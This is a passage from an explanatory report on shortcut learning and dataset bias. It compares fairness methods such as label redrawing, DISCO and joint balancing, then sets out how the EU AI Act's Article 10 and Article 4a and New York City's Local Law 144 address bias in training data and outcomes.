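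These reversals are weaker evidence about causal direction than they seem. The competing graphs imply the same independences, so if each fitted the data perfectly, they would generate the same data and every verdict would stay the same. Some verdicts reversed between two versions of one graph that differed only in arrow strength. The method therefore also detects sensitivity to small changes in the data and to imperfect fit. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it cannot account for the unrecorded attribute suspected in CelebA. The practices tested also did not include balancing.

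A team can still list the graphs it finds plausible and work out what balancing would do under each. For the 800 examples, balancing is safe if the label causes the core signal, or if someone selected the examples by label and attribute alone. It does harm if the core signal causes the label and a common cause links the label and attribute. If balancing is safe under every plausible graph, the team doesn't need to know which one is correct.

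A second response is to choose a remedy that does not need the graph. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, ask only that someone sort the columns of a table into those that may influence a decision and those that may not. Their example is hiring for manual labour, where strength may count and gender may not. The method leaves the relationships among all the other columns as they are and redraws the label from the permitted ones:

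P_fair = P(all columns except Y) × P(Y | permitted columns).

On the 800 reviews, redrawing the labels avoids the problem that balancing creates. With detail as the permitted column, a detailed review gets the label "helpful" with probability 3/4 and a vague one with probability 1/4, whatever the tone. Detail and tone stay unrelated because the method doesn't change how often they occur together. The ideal classifier for the new data makes the same predictions as one trained on the original reviews with a full-strength marginal penalty, which had the lowest error in the new shop. On the 800 images from the start of this section, redrawing the labels also gives predictions of 3/4 and 1/4, the same as balancing. The method therefore works on both datasets, and its user doesn't need to know which kind they have.

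The method needs the core signal as a column, so it cannot help with photographs. Sorting the columns requires a causal judgement, and if someone wrongly permits a column that is a proxy for gender, the bias passes through it. The method also assumes that the independences in the data match those in the true graph. On a census dataset with 28 attributes, Zheng and colleagues reduced their measure of discrimination by 59 to 77%, depending on the classifier, and lost less than 0.7% in predictive performance. They measured that performance against the original labels, which may be biased.

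*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) takes a third approach, which requires only part of the causal graph. It assumes that the label causes the input and that the team has recorded the attributes behind the shortcuts. It proves that the independence that the conditional penalty enforces is enough whether an attribute is linked to the label as a common cause, through selection, or as an effect of the label. It measures dependence by distance correlation, which checks whether examples that are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in another. This measure can handle several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as the angle of the light.

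On Waterbirds, with shortcuts in the training data but not the test data, the penalty raised accuracy averaged over the two labels from 73.0% to 87.4%. A rival penalty reached 89.4%, and a network trained on unbiased pictures reached 90.8%. Kavak and colleagues acknowledge that a network that always gives the same answer also meets their requirement. This may have been the problem on CelebA. They chose their settings using unbiased validation data, which would normally reveal such a network. Many teams don't have such data.

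The method assumes one arrow, and that arrow is what distinguishes the 800 reviews from the 800 X-rays, so applying the method to the reviews would penalise the feature the classifier should use. The method also needs a complete list of attributes. Kavak and colleagues tested this with artificial images of shapes, in which the network had to judge size and two other properties acted as shortcuts. Penalising both almost eliminated the network's reliance on them. When they recorded only one, reliance on both fell substantially but did not disappear.

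## The EU AI Act: what a rule on training data can secure

The developers in the cases so far chose to balance their data, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will soon oblige some developers to look for bias in theirs. The Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, and its Article 10 deals with data. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer.

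### What Article 10 requires

The current text of *Article 10*, published online by the European Commission, covers training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable, for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them.

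Article 10 does not mention balancing, set a ratio for any group or name a statistical test. Joint balancing could be an appropriate measure, but a provider could choose another. The Act doesn't define "bias" either, as Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated*.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July. They left the data requirements alone but changed the dates and the rules on sensitive data:

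| | Original Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data, bias examination, corrective measures | Article 10(2) to (4) | Unchanged |
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias | Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems | Article 4a, also for deployers and for other AI systems and models |
| Start of the duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
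| Start of the duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

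### Representative data can still contain a shortcut

Suppose a hiring program learns from 100 past applicants, with sex as the attribute and "suitable" as the label. The two datasets below use the same four numbers in a different order:

| | First dataset, suitable | First dataset, unsuitable | Second dataset, suitable | Second dataset, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
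| Men | 45 | 5 | 45 | 45 |

In the first dataset, half of the 100 applicants are women, and half of all applicants have the positive label. But 90% of the men and 10% of the women have that label, so a program that predicts the label from sex alone is right for 90 applicants. In the second dataset, only a tenth of the applicants are women, but half of each sex has the positive label, so sex does not help predict the label.

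The totals put no limit on the dependence. If 50 of the 100 applicants are men, 50 are suitable, and n of the men are suitable, the correlation between being male and being suitable is n/25 − 1. In the first dataset, n is 45 and the correlation is 0.8, but the same totals allow n to be anything from 0 to 50, which gives correlations from −1 to 1.

"Representative" could also mean that every cell has the same share as in the population. That reading would be worse if employers really had judged 90% of men and 10% of women suitable, because an accurate sample would reproduce the link between sex and suitability. Joint balancing would give each applicant a weight of 5 in the small cells and 0.56 in the large ones. The totals for sex and suitability would stay the same, but the cells would no longer match the population. Article 10 requires representativeness "in view of the intended purpose",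 which may permit some mismatch, but it doesn't specify how much.

Article 10 also allows a provider to meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, such as X-rays pooled from two hospitals. Pooling can make the data more representative of patients, but it can also make the disease correlate with the hospital.

Representation matters more clearly for testing. The second dataset has only five suitable women, so a single mistake changes the measured accuracy for them by 20 percentage points. A provider with so few cases can hardly tell whether the program treats suitable women and suitable men alike.

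### Missing groups and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of poor representation and biased labels. In one experiment, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data as it was and measured the gap in true positive rates between the two groups. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column measures how well the other features reveal the attribute, on the ranking scale where guessing scores 50:

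| Task and attribute | Original data | Group left out | One fifth of its positive labels changed | All changed | Attribute revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93 |
| Income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 99 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69 |
| Local crime rate, ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 98 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68 |
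| Credit risk, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 100 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89 |

Leaving the group out widened the gap significantly in two of the eight settings and narrowed it significantly in one. Changing all the positive labels widened it significantly in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation. That is fair for most of these settings but not for income and sex, where leaving out all the women did as much damage as mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women.

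Spurious dependence can explain the difference. A training set without women contains no link between sex and income, and what the model learns from men may also apply to women. Changing women's labels creates or strengthens such a link, which the model can use if the other features predict sex. The two settings without a significant effect, reoffending and employment, are also those where the features predict the attribute least well.

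Ceccon and colleagues add that once a fifth of the labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight settings, but most of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Balancing wouldn't repair such data either, because weights can restore the share of women with a positive label but leave the same women mislabelled. The Article 10 requirement closest to this problem is that data be as free of errors as possible.

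### Balancing needs data that the law restricts

Joint balancing requires someone to know which cell each person belongs to, because a table of counts is enough to calculate the weights but not to apply them. For some attributes, this conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that work against bias often involves the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) treats the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

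The strictest rules apply to "special categories" of data. The annotated text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider could balance the 100 applicants by either under the ordinary rules for personal data. Balancing by ethnicity or disability is harder because it requires data from the special categories.

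Article 4a allows a provider to use special categories "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects privacy with up-to-date methods, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
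- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The permission already applies, so providers can prepare before their duties begin. It doesn't require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council extended the permission to them because bias can also arise in those cases, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

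The research on guessing cells bears on the first condition. If a method balances the data just as well without the recorded attribute, a regulator could argue that recording it is not strictly necessary. But to check whether the method had worked, a provider would still need to know the attribute for some people. Synthetic data have a similar limit, since the generator that Ibrahim and colleagues used for chest X-rays was trained on images with the patient's sex recorded.

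Deletion also has a cost. If a correction turns out to have failed, the first check is accuracy in every cell, which requires the attribute again. And access to the data is only a start: an article from the IAPP, *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, cautions that having data on ethnicity doesn't mean that an organisation can build a system that does not discriminate. (The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

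### Should the law test data or outcomes?

One argument for regulating data, which Meding attributes to Borgesius and colleagues, is that it tackles bias at its source. Meding also notes that the individual outputs of large models are very hard to predict, and that providers don't always know how others will use their systems. But a provider can at least examine its own data before anyone uses the system.

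Defenders of Article 10 could also argue in its favour that it requires data practices covering where the data came from, how people collected and labelled them, and what the provider assumes they measure. This kind of information distinguishes the 800 product reviews from the moderator's dataset with the same counts, whereas testing a classifier's outcomes would not.

Meding nevertheless considers the focus on data too narrow, because design choices in the algorithm can also cause unfairness. The collapse of some networks during long training on CelebA supports his view, as does the example of the faulty scanner, where checking labels and attributes would have revealed no problem.

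Other parts of the Act address outcomes, but only partly. According to Meding, Article 15(4) requires measures against biased outputs only if a system keeps learning after its release and those outputs may feed back into it. The technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. None of these provisions limits how much outcomes may differ between groups.

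General non-discrimination law may fill part of this gap. It prohibits treating people worse because of a protected attribute. It also prohibits neutral-looking rules that put a group at a disadvantage, unless they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate means. The 2026 amendments clarify how public bodies that enforce these rights can obtain a provider's documentation through market surveillance authorities. That documentation could provide evidence about the training data in a case about discriminatory outcomes.

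In practice, the two kinds of test overlap. To detect biased labels, Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier on the dataset and compare how well it ranks people in each group. They measure representation by subtracting one group's share from the other's, which gives zero for the first set of 100 applicants.

Much will depend on technical standards, because providers who follow an official one can presume they comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, take a broader view of bias than Article 10 does. A CEN/CLC technical report (2023) also covers testing, evaluation and use. The draft European standard on bias, listed in Germany as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers algorithm design choices as well as data. But Meding doubts that standards can always require more than the Act does. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*,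 question whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to decide what counts as bias. They also warn that the standards may be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a direct test of outcomes. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group. A tool that reproduced the labels of the first 100 applicants would select 10% of the women and 90% of the men, a ratio of 0.11. A tool that reproduced the labels of the second set would have a ratio of 1. The audit would therefore distinguish the two datasets, but the law requires employers only to publish the results and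 sets no minimum ratio.

This ratio measures demographic parity, so if the groups really differed in suitability, a coin toss would score better than a tool that makes no mistakes. The audit also doesn't show whether a low ratio comes from a shortcut, biased labels or a real difference, and each calls for a different remedy. It still requires recorded attributes. If a European provider wanted the same kind of audit by ethnicity, Article 4a would bar any other party from accessing the data, which, read literally, would exclude an independent auditor.
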